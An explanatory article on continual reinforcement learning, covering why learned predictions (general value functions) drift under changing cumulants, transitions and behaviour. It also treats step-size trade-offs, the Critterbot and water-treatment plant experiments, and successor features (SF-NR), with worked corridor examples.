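# Continual learning under non-stationary rewards and cumulants: why learned predictions drift and how replay and meta-learning cope

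## Predictions, cumulants and why they drift

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents such as programs or robots learn by acting. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Much of the field trains an agent on one narrow task and then stops, but in continual reinforcement learning the agent keeps learning. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes an ideal agent that learns online with no fixed training set, keeps earlier abilities, builds on them, and recovers quickly when its circumstances change.

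Besides learning how to earn reward, such an agent can learn many predictions at once, each about the future of one signal, such as how far away the next wall is or how much food a certain place will yield. A prediction that was right last week may be wrong today for several reasons, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### A corridor with a goal at its end

An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a goal in cell 5. At each time step it moves one cell left or right, though a move left from cell 1 leaves it in place. After reaching the goal, it starts again from cell 1. The agent's *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here is the cell it occupies. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go right" and "toss a coin" are both policies.

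Now pick a signal to predict. Reaching the goal yields 1 and every other step yields 0. This signal is the *cumulant*, the quantity whose accumulated future sum the prediction concerns. In most of reinforcement learning the cumulant is the reward, but any number the agent can observe will do. The *discount*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the contribution of later steps. The *return* from time t is the discounted sum of the cumulants to come:

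G(t) = C(t+1) + γ(t+1) · G(t+1)

*Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (McLeod, Lo and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition, which lets the discount differ from one transition to another. In the corridor, γ is 0.9 everywhere except on entering the goal, where it is 0. A discount of zero ends the sum there, although the agent carries on. An agent that always goes right therefore has a return of 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3, 0.81 from cell 2 and 0.729 from cell 1. When the return is random, the correct prediction is the average return, or *value*.

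A policy, a discount and a cumulant together define a predictive question, and a *general value function* (GVF) gives its answer for every state. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) built an architecture from many independent learners, which they called demons. Each demon answers one such question and has its own policy, reward function and termination function. The definition of a GVF requires neither rewards nor a choice of actions. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026), which applies GVFs to equipment that wears out, defines them for a random process with no actions. In the corridor, a cumulant of 1 on every step and a discount of 1 up to the goal give a GVF that counts the steps left, which is 4 from cell 1.

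The policy in the question need not be the one the agent follows. The *target policy* is the policy a prediction is about, and the *behaviour policy* is the one the agent follows while it gathers data. Learning about one policy while following another is *off-policy learning*. For example, an agent that tosses a coin in every cell to choose its direction can still learn what would follow from always going right. One way to do this is to attach predictions to pairs of state and action, as McLeod and colleagues do. If the coin sends the agent left from cell 3 to cell 2, the update for "left from cell 3" uses 0.9 times the prediction for "right from cell 2", because the target policy would go right there. The correct value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and the agent can learn it without ever completing the walk in one go.

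The usual method for learning such predictions is *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. After each move from a state s to a next state s′, the agent corrects its prediction V(s):

V(s) ← V(s) + a · [C + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The *step size* a, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the discrepancy in the brackets that each update removes. The agent uses its own prediction at s′ in place of the part of the return it has not yet seen, so it can update without waiting for the whole return. This is called bootstrapping. If every prediction starts at 0 and a = 0.1, the agent's first pass to the right changes only cell 4's prediction, to 0.1. On the second pass, cell 4's prediction rises to 0.19, and cell 3's changes for the first time, to 0.009. After many passes, the four predictions settle at 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

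### Where the drift comes from

The simplest case of drift is a change in the cumulant. McLeod and colleagues give the example of food in one location that slowly runs out. If the goal in the corridor is a food store that falls from 1 to 0.5, every correct prediction halves, even though nothing about moving through the corridor has changed. Successor features use this by learning the movement separately from the cumulant. When a cumulant arrives on every step, small changes add up. At a discount of 0.9, a steady signal of 1 has a value of 10, so raising the signal by 0.1 raises the value by 1.

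The transitions can change instead. If the floor becomes slippery, so that half of all moves to the right fail and leave the agent in place, the value of always going right falls to 0.91 in cell 4 and to 0.50 in cell 1, even though the goal still gives a reward of 1. The drop is larger farther from the goal because the agent has more cells in which it can slip. A smaller reward at the goal would scale all four predictions by the same factor, but the slippery floor changes each by a different factor, so multiplying the old predictions by a single number can't correct them.

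A change in the agent's behaviour can shift its predictions even when the cumulant and floor stay the same. Most agents describe states by features, and states with features in common share weights. Suppose cells 3 and 4 must share a single number. Their correct values are 0.9 and 1, so the best compromise depends on how much each cell counts. McLeod and colleagues measure error as the square root of a weighted sum of squared errors over states and actions, and they point out that in off-policy learning the weights depend on how often the behaviour policy visits each state. With equal visits, the number with the least squared error is 0.95. If the agent starts to loiter near the goal, so that four visits in five fall on cell 4, the best number becomes 0.98. TD learning with features minimises a somewhat different quantity, the projected Bellman error, which uses the same weights. The weighting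 makes no difference to a table with one entry per cell, which can hold all four correct values, provided the agent keeps visiting every state.

Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, distinguish *real* drift, where the right answer for an old input changes, from *virtual* drift, where the inputs change but the old answers remain correct. The depleted store and the slippery floor are real drift, while loitering near the goal is virtual drift. Cossu and colleagues note that reinforcement learners face virtual drift even in a fixed environment, because learning changes the agent's actions and therefore its observations. Memory of old data protects against virtual drift, but under real drift the answers in that data contradict the new ones.

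TD learning also changes its own targets as it learns. In the walk above, the cumulant, the floor and the behaviour were all constant, but the target for cell 3, which is 0.9 times the current prediction at cell 4, rose from 0 to 0.09, 0.171 and 0.244 over the first four passes, on its way to 0.9. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the label "cat" does not change when the model does, and adds that an error in a later estimate can spread back into earlier ones. The targets settle if everything else stays constant and the method converges.

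The problem gets worse when the agent improves its target policy as it learns, as most reinforcement learners do. The correct values then change too, even if the environment doesn't. *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2009) gives this as a reason for *tracking*, which means following a moving target with continual updates instead of converging to a fixed answer. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also lists policy improvement separately from bootstrapping and the shift in visited states. A GVF with a fixed target policy isn't affected by policy improvement, but it is still subject to the other causes.

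Finally, some drift comes from limits on what the agent can observe. Suppose the reward at the goal is 1 by day and 0 by night, and the agent has no clock. The world follows a fixed rule, but the agent's predictions go wrong twice a day. Khetarpal and colleagues note that any problem whose transitions and rewards vary with time is equivalent to a fixed problem in which time is an unobserved part of the state. A clock would let the agent keep two fixed predictions and never relearn either, but without one it must track the changes or settle on an average that is wrong at every hour. Discarding old evidence isn't safe here either. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, study agents that adapt through their recorded history while their weights stay fixed, and observe that stale evidence can become useful again when an old regime returns.

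### How closely a constant step size can follow

Khetarpal and colleagues also warn that if the world can change in any way, there is no consistent signal to learn from. Any analysis has to assume some pattern of change, and a random walk is a convenient one. In this model, a target, such as the reward at the goal, takes a random step with mean zero and variance q between readings. The agent reads the target with noise of mean zero and variance r, and moves its estimate a fraction a of the way towards each reading. All the steps and noise terms are independent.

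Write e for the error, estimate minus target, just before a reading. The update shrinks the old error to (1 − a)e and lets in a fraction a of the noise, and then the target takes its next step:

new e = (1 − a)e + a · noise − step

Square both sides and average. The three parts are independent, so the cross terms vanish. With E for the mean squared error,

new E = (1 − a)²E + a²r + q

In the steady state the old E and the new E are equal. Since 1 − (1 − a)² = a(2 − a),

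E = (a²r + q) / (a(2 − a))

Noise contributes ar/(2 − a), which grows with the step size a, and lag contributes q/(a(2 − a)), which shrinks as a increases towards 1.

McLeod and colleagues put two signals into a maze that sit at the extremes of this trade-off. One is a slow drifter, whose steps have variance 0.01 and which the agent reads exactly. The other is a fresh random draw around a fixed mean every time, with variance 25, so there is nothing to learn beyond the mean. The formula gives these steady errors:

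| Step size a | Slow drifter (q = 0.01, r = 0) | Pure noise (q = 0, r = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

No single step size suits both signals. The error on the drifting signal is lowest at a = 1, where the agent copies the last reading. The steady-state error on the noise falls as a approaches 0, but a smaller step size takes longer to reach that steady state. The shared value that minimises the sum of the two errors is about 0.02, and it leaves each prediction with an error of about 0.25. That is nearly five times the drifting signal's error at a = 0.1 and twice the noise's error at a = 0.01.

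For a signal with drift variance q per step and noise variance r, the best step size a solves a²r + aq − q = 0. When q is much smaller than r, a is roughly the square root of q/r. The agent usually does not know this ratio, and the ratio may change over time, which is the argument for learning step sizes from data. The formula also applies only if the learner can still move its prediction a fraction a of the way toward each new observation, and neural networks can gradually lose that ability.

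An agent in a corridor observes the goal's reward only when it reaches the goal. If the drifting reward moves 20 steps between visits, q becomes 0.2, and the error at a = 0.1 rises from 0.053 to 1.05. More frequent visits would reduce this error, but not the steady error on the pure-noise reward.

The other complication is that TD learning passes news back one cell at a time. Let the payment climb by 0.1 on every pass, with a = 0.1. The prediction at cell 4 settles 1.0 behind the correct value. Cell 3 follows cell 4's lagging prediction with a lag of its own, and so on down the corridor, until cell 1 settles about 2.9 behind, although its correct value climbs only 0.073 per pass. (That is for the one-step update given above. Variants that carry each correction back over several steps shorten the chain.)

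A constant step size can also help when the environment is stationary. Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, constructed a small stationary problem in which tracking beats any converging algorithm, and found the same advantage when they applied TD learning to computer Go.

### When the noise is correlated over time

The derivation assumed that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. This often fails for an agent, because successive readings come from neighbouring states, and a hidden variable that pushes one reading up will probably push up the next.

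Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, a paper of October 2026, covers this case. Each round has its own linear update rule, which would converge on the current target if the learner could apply it over and over without noise. The learner gets one noisy application, moves a fraction a of the way, and then the rule may change. Averaged over T rounds, the expected squared error is at most

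D/(aκT) + aτr/(κ(2 − aκ)) + w/(a²κ²)

Here D is the squared error at the start and w is the target's average squared movement per round. The constant κ measures how strongly an exact update pulls towards the target. It is 1 for direct readings and 1 − γ for value functions, or 0.1 when the discount γ is 0.9. The factor τ accounts for correlation between readings and is 1 when the noise is independent. If the correlation is multiplied by χ with each step of separation, τ is (1 + χ)/(1 − χ), or 19 when χ is 0.9.

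With κ and τ both 1, the noise term is the ar/(2 − a) of the random-walk formula. The movement term is larger, because it divides by a² where the random-walk formula divides by a(2 − a). At a = 0.1 and a mean squared step of 0.01, the bound allows a squared error of 1.0 from movement, while random steps produce only 0.053 because they partly cancel. A target that climbs 0.1 every round leaves the tracker 1.0 behind, which gives exactly the squared error the bound allows.

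Khodadadian also calculates that, for a fixed target, correlation multiplies the independent-noise error by exactly (1 + (1 − a)χ)/(1 − (1 − a)χ). For the pure-noise signal, with r = 25 and χ = 0.9, this raises the error from 1.32 to 12.5 at a = 0.1, and from 0.13 to 2.2 at a = 0.01. The multiplier comes near the full τ of 19 only when the tracker averages over a much longer period than the correlation lasts. If the correlation lasts far longer than the averaging period, the error approaches 25, the variance of the noise. The tracker is then following the noise as though it were drift, and the two look alike over a short stretch of data.

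A better estimator would not help much. If the step size is tuned to the problem, the bound grows as τ to the power 2/3, which is about sevenfold for τ = 19, and the tuned step size shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. Khodadadian proves that in a one-dimensional Gaussian model, over a specified range of target movement, no method can improve on the worst case by more than a constant factor, even if it knows τ and sees all the readings, including future ones.

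Correlation in the noise can also reduce the error. In *A Diffusion Approximation for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Features under Markovian Noise*, Forzo, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues (2026) analyse TD learning with a constant step size and a fixed target. They trace the remaining error to the long-run covariance of the noise, which is the sum of its correlations at every time lag. These correlations can be positive or negative. If a reading that is too high tends to precede one that is too low, the errors partly cancel. With χ = −0.5 and a = 0.1, the multiplier above is 0.38, and the error falls from 1.32 to 0.50.

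When the right step size is unknown, Khodadadian runs several trackers side by side, with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and gives more weight to those whose past predictions were closer to an extra, unbiased observation of the target. A thousand rounds need only 11 trackers. The total error is at most that of the best tracker plus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of trackers. The extra observations take the most work. For value functions they come from simulated walks, and the corridor's four non-goal cells at a discount of 0.9 would need 40 simulator calls per round on average.

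The application to TD learning has even stricter conditions. It assumes a simulator that can sample from every state in every round, a sequence of changes fixed before learning begins, and transitions that change only in ways that preserve the long-run share of time spent in each state. An agent walking down a corridor has no such simulator. The slippery floor violates the condition on transitions because it doubles the time spent in cells 1 to 4 without changing the time spent at the goal. A food store that the agent empties by eating violates the condition that changes be fixed in advance. Khodadadian leaves learning from a single changing stream of experience, which is what most continual learners do, as an open problem.

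### Meta-learning and replay

In *meta-learning*, a second learning process adjusts something that the first takes as given, such as its step size. Khetarpal and colleagues describe the common protocol as training on many tasks, then testing on tasks from roughly the same distribution. An agent that adapts its own step sizes instead meta-learns within one unbroken stream.

*Replay* stores past transitions and mixes them into later updates, so the agent learns from each one more than once and keeps training on experience from earlier conditions. A transition stored in the corridor correctly records where a move right from cell 4 leads for as long as the floor stays the same, but the cumulant stored with it is the value the goal gave that day, which may since have changed.

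## Robots and a water-treatment plant that learn many predictions at once

A robot with dozens of sensors must update all its predictions before the next reading arrives, often within a tenth of a second. Researchers in Alberta, Canada, tried this kind of rapid prediction on a custom-built mobile robot, the Critterbot, and later applied it to a drinking-water treatment plant. The robot's environment stayed nearly constant during the experiments, but conditions at the plant changed.

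### Eight policies from one stream of random actions

The Critterbot is a comma-shaped robot on three wheels, with sensors for light, heat, magnetic fields, nearby obstacles and the state of its own motors. In one of the *Horde* experiments, the robot chose at random between turning left, turning right and stopping, while eight demons each learned a policy to maximise a different sensor reading. One policy pointed the robot's tail at a wall, and another spun the robot as fast as it would go.

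The random behaviour rarely matched any of these policies for more than a few steps in a row. The learning rule, a form of TD learning called GQ(λ), handles this mismatch with a ratio, which is the probability of the chosen action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Each demon also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recently active features that lets one correction apply to several earlier steps. At every step, the demon multiplies the trace by the ratio. For a coin-tossing agent in the corridor that is learning about "always go right", the ratio is 2 after a right move and 0 after a left move. A left move therefore erases the record of earlier steps, but the demon still learns the value of that left move.

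After 100,000 steps (just under three hours), the researchers switched learning off and let each policy control the robot. All eight performed close to the best possible. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight one after another would have taken 200,000. Parallel learning halved the robot time, and a ninth demon would have needed no extra time, provided that the random behaviour covered what it needed to learn.

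In another *Horde* experiment, the researchers caused drift deliberately. One demon predicted how many time steps a spinning wheel would take to stop. The researchers ran the robot on carpet, then suspended it in the air, then put it on a wooden floor. The demon's only features were eight ranges of wheel speed, which did not distinguish these conditions. After each change, its prediction was wrong at first, then moved to the new correct value over repeated stops. Because the researchers made the changes themselves, the cause of the error is certain.

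### Two thousand predictions in 55 milliseconds

In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) used the same robot to test how many predictions a laptop could learn in real time. "Nexting" is psychologists' word for the constant small predictions that people and animals make about what they will sense next. The robot followed the walls of a pen about two metres across, with a lamp at one edge, and completed a lap roughly every 40 seconds. It learned 2,160 predictions, using 53 sensor readings and 487 of its own input features as cumulants, each at four time scales. At ten steps per second, the discounts of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875 gave time scales of about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds.

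The program converted the sensor readings into 6,065 features by dividing each sensor's range into overlapping intervals, and doing the same for some pairs of sensors. At any moment, 457 features equal 1 and the rest equal 0. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so computing one means adding 457 weights, and computing all 2,160 takes about a million additions. The whole cycle, including learning, took 55 of the available 100 milliseconds, or about 25 microseconds per prediction, and used 400 megabytes of memory.

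Learning more predictions from the same experience adds little computation, because most of the work doesn't depend on what is being predicted. The robot moves once and the program computes the features once, however many predictions use them. The eligibility trace depends only on the features, the discount and a decay setting common to all the predictions, so four traces, one for each discount, would be enough for all 2,160. Each extra prediction needs its own cumulant and 6,065 weights.

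To measure accuracy, the team logged 120,000 steps, or three hours and twenty minutes, and then computed the actual returns from later readings. They also used least squares to find the fixed weights on the same features that gave the lowest squared error over the whole log. Any error left with those weights is due to the limits of the features. For the light sensor at the 8-second scale, the learned weights were almost as accurate as this benchmark by the end, and most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes.

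The same result limits what we can conclude about drift from this experiment. If one fixed set of weights, chosen with hindsight, does as well as weights that keep changing, then conditions in the pen were close to stationary, and the robot mostly didn't need to keep learning once it had found good weights.

The one visible exception was a jump in the error of the light predictions when the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, which overheated about every 14 minutes. The robot's behaviour had changed, but the lamp had not. On a normal lap the light reading peaks and then falls. While the robot is parked beside the lamp the reading stays at 1, so the correct 8-second prediction is 80, the discounted sum of an endless run of ones. The weights probably shifted towards that value and had to shift back when the robot drove off.

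### A plant fed by a river

The water-treatment plant mixes chemicals into river water so that dissolved solids clump together, then draws the water through a membrane filter. Several times a day it backwashes the filter, reversing the flow to clean it. In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) used logs from 480 sensors that each report once a second, or about 15 billion readings a year. They dropped the sensors whose readings never changed, which left 185. Each prediction took one sensor's reading as its cumulant and used a discount of 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 seconds. The agent made predictions but did not control the plant.

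The plant's data stream changes in many ways. In winter the river is cold and clear under ice, and the spring melt brings more water, mud and organic matter. Sensors collect dirt and moisture until an operator cleans them. The plant runs a maintenance test at 4:30 every morning, which a predictor can learn, but staff also shut the plant down at irregular times. A fire in the town can suddenly raise demand for water. Because the plant's sensors don't record upstream weather or farm runoff, Janjua and colleagues treat much of the apparent change as the effect of hidden state.

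The experiment compared two predictors that began as the same neural network, trained offline on logged data. One stayed frozen, and the other made a TD update after every new reading. "Deployment" here means processing later logs in their original order, which is equivalent to running live for an agent that takes no actions.

The frozen predictor did well when trained on four days of data and tested on the fifth. For a harder test, the researchers trained on data from 1–23 November 2022, used the last week of November to choose the online step size, and tested on the first week of December. They also kept only one reading in ten, which extended the predictions to about 1,000 seconds ahead. For incoming water temperature and membrane pressure, both predictors started far from the actual return. The one that kept learning soon moved close to the return and followed it for the rest of the week,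 while the frozen one did not adjust.

This is direct evidence that learning in deployment can help, but it is limited to plotted curves for two sensors over one week. Janjua and colleagues give no error figure for either predictor, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The longer prediction horizon may also have made the frozen predictor's task harder, regardless of drift. They also didn't try a simpler remedy, a running correction for the frozen predictor's average error. If that error was roughly constant, the correction would have closed much of the gap between the two predictors without relearning.

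In a follow-up study, *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the delay before deployment, using logs from a pilot plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. They trained a predictor of membrane pressure offline, then let it continue learning, with a range of step sizes, on data from one week, one month and three months after the training logs ended. The smallest step sizes, which leave a predictor almost frozen, did well after one week but worse at the longer delays. The season also changed, from April to July, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the delay. Still, the results suggest that a frozen predictor's performance over a few days is a poor guide to its performance after a few months.

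Neither study establishes which change caused the errors. A clogged filter raises the real pressure, while a dirty sensor changes only the reading. Staff actions can also change the data, possibly after a delay. In *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2022) changed the dose of a treatment chemical at the pilot plant. Organic carbon in the filtered water began to respond after about 30 minutes and levelled off only after about three hours.

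The right remedy depends on the cause. A predictor may be able to reuse next spring what it learned last spring, but anything it learned from a dirty sensor is useless once someone cleans the sensor. Janjua and colleagues could partly identify the cause from their existing logs. They know when operators cleaned certain sensors, so they could compare a frozen predictor's errors just before and just after a cleaning, within a single operating mode. They could also retrain the network in hindsight on the test week's data, much as Modayil and colleagues did with least squares. Any error that remained would suggest that the inputs lack information, while the error that retraining removed would suggest drift.

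### Why step sizes and features are harder to share

The nexting robot used one step size for all 2,160 predictions and had no trouble with convergence. Conditions were favourable because the team had scaled every reading to lie between 0 and 1, the robot repeated the same lap, and each prediction had separate weights. They set the step size to 0.1/457 so that an update, which changes 457 active weights at once, would move the prediction a tenth of the way to its target (further, once the trace is counted). They didn't test whether separate step sizes would have lowered the error.

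A single step size is harder to justify at the plant, where the signals differ in drift and noise. Janjua and colleagues chose step sizes separately for each sensor. In the five-day experiments they tried five values for offline training and five for online learning, which made 25 combinations per sensor, or 4,625 for all 185 sensors. The online values spanned a factor of 10,000. They judged each combination on only the last 4,000 seconds of the training logs, a little over an hour, and the step size that does best over an hour may not suit a change that takes a month. Coblin and colleagues tried to choose step sizes in advance by simulating the plant from old logs, but the best values in simulation fell in much the same range whichever month they simulated, and the simulation results didn't match those on the real data.

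Sharing features between demons is difficult because different predictions need different features. The *Horde* demon that predicted stopping time used ranges of wheel speed, while another, which predicted the time until the robot hit an obstacle, used 26 ranges of an infrared distance sensor. Neither set of features would work for the other prediction. A table with every combination of the two would have 208 cells, and the data for each wheel-speed range would be spread over 26 of them, so the stopping-time demon would learn more slowly. Modayil and colleagues avoided this by using a large set of overlapping features, designed by hand and fixed in advance.

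If several predictions share features learned by a neural network, an update for one prediction changes the inputs to all the others. Without rescaling, the long-range errors could also dominate the shared features, because a sensor that reads between 0 and 1 has returns of up to 80 at the robot's longest time scale and up to 1 at its shortest.

Separate networks avoid this interference but require many more weights. The plant's network took in 185 readings, a running average of each, and 14 numbers describing the operating mode. Its 722,945 weights match a design with a single output, which means one network per sensor. Covering all 185 sensors at one time scale would take about 134 million weights, and each prediction would need 119 times as many weights as on the robot.

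### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that most reinforcement learning systems stop learning once they are deployed. One exception they describe is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect new user responses and update the model every one and a half to two hours. The ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders since 2021 with a system that updates its value estimates from live results. Both systems learn to increase a reward, not to make many predictions about different signals.

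The same is true of the robots in *Learning While Deploying* (2026). Their success rate on long tasks was 0.79 after offline training and 0.91 with online learning. The water study lacks such a numerical comparison, but this one measures completed tasks, so it can't show how much of the gain came from more accurate predictions.

Drayton Valley has moved from prediction to control. According to Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations*, a project there with RL Core Technologies pointed to cuts of 13% in chemical use and 15% in water wasted by backwashing. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *From Research to Reality* reports that the company's system is at three water and wastewater sites. In a June 2026 announcement on Business Wire, RL Core promised automatic adjustment to seasons, changes in the incoming water and worn equipment. These accounts give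 savings but no prediction errors, and they don't compare the system with a frozen copy of itself.

In 2011 Modayil and colleagues expected their method to reach millions of predictions within a decade. None of the papers on these newer systems reports even as many as the robot's 2,160. Hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a million predictions like the robot's would need about six billion weights. At four bytes each, those weights would take up about 24 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary server.

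## Successor features tracking a drifting cumulant in a T-maze

Each predictor at the water-treatment plant used a single set of weights to represent both how the plant moves from one condition to the next and what a sensor reads in each condition. If only the readings drift, the predictor still has to revise those combined weights. Successor features represent these two kinds of knowledge separately. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a producer with a fairly stable production line and prices that vary a lot. A forecast of how much of each good the line will produce can stay useful for months, and multiplying it by today's prices gives an up-to-date income forecast.

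McLeod and colleagues applied this split to GVFs whose cumulants drift while the agent learns. They tested it in a T-shaped maze and proved a convergence result, but the experiment is more convincing than the proof.

### Splitting a prediction into two factors

Describe each pair of state S and action A by a list of d numbers, the *reward features* x(S, A). Suppose that one list of d *cumulant weights*, w, turns these features into the expected immediate cumulant:

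c(S, A) = x(S, A) · w

The dot means "multiply matching entries and add the results". The corridor needs only one feature, equal to 1 for the move from cell 4 into the goal and 0 for every other move. Its weight w equals the reward for reaching the goal.

The correct prediction Q(S, A) is the average discounted sum of cumulants that follow when the target policy chooses every later action. Write x₀ for the features of the present pair, x₁ for those of the next pair, and so on, with E for the average:

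Q(S, A) = E[x₀ · w + γ x₁ · w + γ² x₂ · w + …]

The same w appears in every term, so it can come outside:

Q(S, A) = E[x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …] · w = ψ(S, A) · w

The list ψ(S, A) contains the *successor features*, the expected discounted sums of future reward features under the target policy. If the discount varies, as it does at the corridor's goal, a product of discounts replaces each power of γ, but the argument is otherwise the same. For an agent that always goes right, ψ is 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.729 in cell 1. When the food store falls from 1 to 0.5, w becomes 0.5 and the four successor features stay the same, so the value of cell 1 becomes 0.729 × 0.5, or about 0.36.

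Each successor feature is a GVF whose cumulant is a reward feature. On average, it equals the current feature plus the discounted successor feature of the next state-action pair, so TD learning can estimate it like any other prediction.

The idea goes back to Dayan (1993), who argued in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* that a learner should generalise between two states to the extent that similar states follow them. Dayan used TD learning to build the successor representation, which describes states on this principle. Its discounted form lists how much time the agent can expect to spend in each state from now on, with later visits counting for less. For an agent in cell 1 that always goes right, the entries for cells 1 to 4 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The reward arrives when the agent leaves cell 4, so only the entry for that cell matters for the food store.

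Barreto and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of features, which also works in continuous spaces and can be used with a neural network as the estimator. They pointed out that when either the transitions or the rewards change, the agent has to relearn only the part that changed. They tested an agent on a sequence of tasks, each with its own reward function. The T-maze has no separate tasks, and one of its cumulants changes slightly at every time step.

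The derivation takes w outside the average, which assumes that w stays the same throughout the future. Continual drift violates this assumption. This is harmless if w follows a random walk whose steps average zero, because its expected future level is its present level. But if a food store shrinks by the same amount every day, the agent will find less food on arrival than there is now, so its prediction will be too high even if it knows today's w exactly.

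Drift also weakens an argument for the method's generality. Barreto and colleagues note that representing the reward as a weighted sum of features is not restrictive, because one of the features could be the reward itself. With a drifting cumulant, that feature would drift too, and the agent would have to track its successor feature, which is the original problem. The method helps only if the features stay fixed and changing the weights is enough to account for the drift.

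### SF-NR line by line

McLeod and colleagues call their algorithm SF-NR, for "successor features for non-stationary rewards". It runs once per transition and takes as input the state S, the action A, the next state S′, the cumulant C, the discount γ, the target policy and the current estimates.

The first two lines look up the reward features x(S, A) and the estimated successor features ψ(S, A). The third line computes the successor features to expect at S′. It takes the estimate for each possible next action and averages them, using the target policy's probabilities:

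ψ′ = sum over actions b of π(b | S′) · ψ(S′, b)

As in the corridor, only the target policy's choice at S′ counts, whatever the agent does next.

A loop then computes a separate TD error for each of the d features:

δₘ = xₘ + γψ′ₘ − ψₘ

This is the TD error from the corridor with a reward feature in place of the cumulant. In a table, the algorithm moves each ψₘ(S, A) towards its target with step size a. If a network or a weighted sum of features produces the estimates, the algorithm multiplies each error by the gradient of ψₘ, sums the results, and updates all the weights at once.

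The last line updates the cumulant weights:

w ← w + a · (C − x · w) · x

This line is ordinary regression on the cumulant the agent has just observed, and the target includes none of the agent's own predictions. Because the observed cumulant appears only in this line, its drift cannot disturb the successor features. Multiplying by x changes only the weights of currently active features. In the corridor, w changes only on the move into the goal.

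Where ordinary TD learns one prediction, SF-NR learns d successor features for each combination of target policy and discount, plus d weights for each cumulant. This extra learning is most useful when many cumulants share a policy. The Critterbot's 540 signals all concerned the same wall-following behaviour, so one set of successor features at each of its four time scales could have served every signal, provided a few dozen reward features were enough to predict them all. In the T-maze, each GVF has its own policy and its own cumulant, so the GVFs can't share successor features, and any benefit has to come from faster tracking.

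### One pass or four

Suppose the agent has learned the corridor perfectly and the goal's payment then drops from 1 to 0.5. The agent keeps walking from cell 1 to the goal, with a step size of 1, so each update replaces the old estimate completely. The predictions change as follows:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One-step TD, after pass 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
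| One-step TD, after pass 2 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| One-step TD, after pass 3 | 0.729 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| One-step TD, after pass 4 | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| SF-NR, after pass 1 | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

One-step TD propagates a change in the cumulant back one cell per pass, so the change takes k + 1 passes to reach a state k steps before the last one. With SF-NR, a single reading of the cumulant at the goal corrects w, and every state's prediction is right from then on, including those for states the agent has not visited since the change. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe the general difficulty that a local change in the environment alters stored values far from where it happened, because those values depend on the distant future.

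Smaller step sizes widen the gap in the number of passes needed. At a = 0.1, one-step TD needs 7 passes to halve the error in cell 4 and 37 to halve it in cell 1, while SF-NR needs 7 for every cell. If the cumulant instead rises by 0.1 on each pass, w lags by 1.0. SF-NR's prediction for cell 1 lags by only 0.73, compared with 2.9 for one-step TD.

All this assumes that the agent already has accurate successor features. Learning them from scratch takes the same slow chain of updates, and SF-NR at first lags behind one-step TD. If every estimate starts at 0 and a = 0.1, one-step TD puts cell 4's value at 0.52 after seven passes. SF-NR has by then reached 0.52 for both the successor feature and the weight, so its value estimate, their product, is only 0.27. But the agent has to learn the successor features only once, and it avoids repeating that slow learning each time the cumulant changes.

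*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) describes reward features, such as the eigenvectors of the transition matrix, whose successor features can be computed from a formula instead of learned. An eigenvector feature's average value one step later is a fixed multiple m of its present value, so its successor feature is the feature itself divided by 1 − γm. The agent then only has to learn w, by regression, but it needs to know the transitions to find such features.

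Eligibility traces are the standard way to speed up plain TD, and they narrow the gap considerably. Suppose the trace fades by a factor of γλ at each step, with λ = 0.9, and the step size stays at 1. When the agent finds 0.5 at the goal instead of 1, the same correction reaches all four cells at once. That first pass removes 90% of the error in cell 3, 81% in cell 2 and 73% in cell 1. At λ = 1, all the predictions would be right after one pass, as with SF-NR.

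However, a trace reaches only the states on the agent's current walk. If the agent had started in cell 3, cells 1 and 2 would keep their old predictions. Off-policy learning shortens traces further, because any move the target policy would never make erases them.

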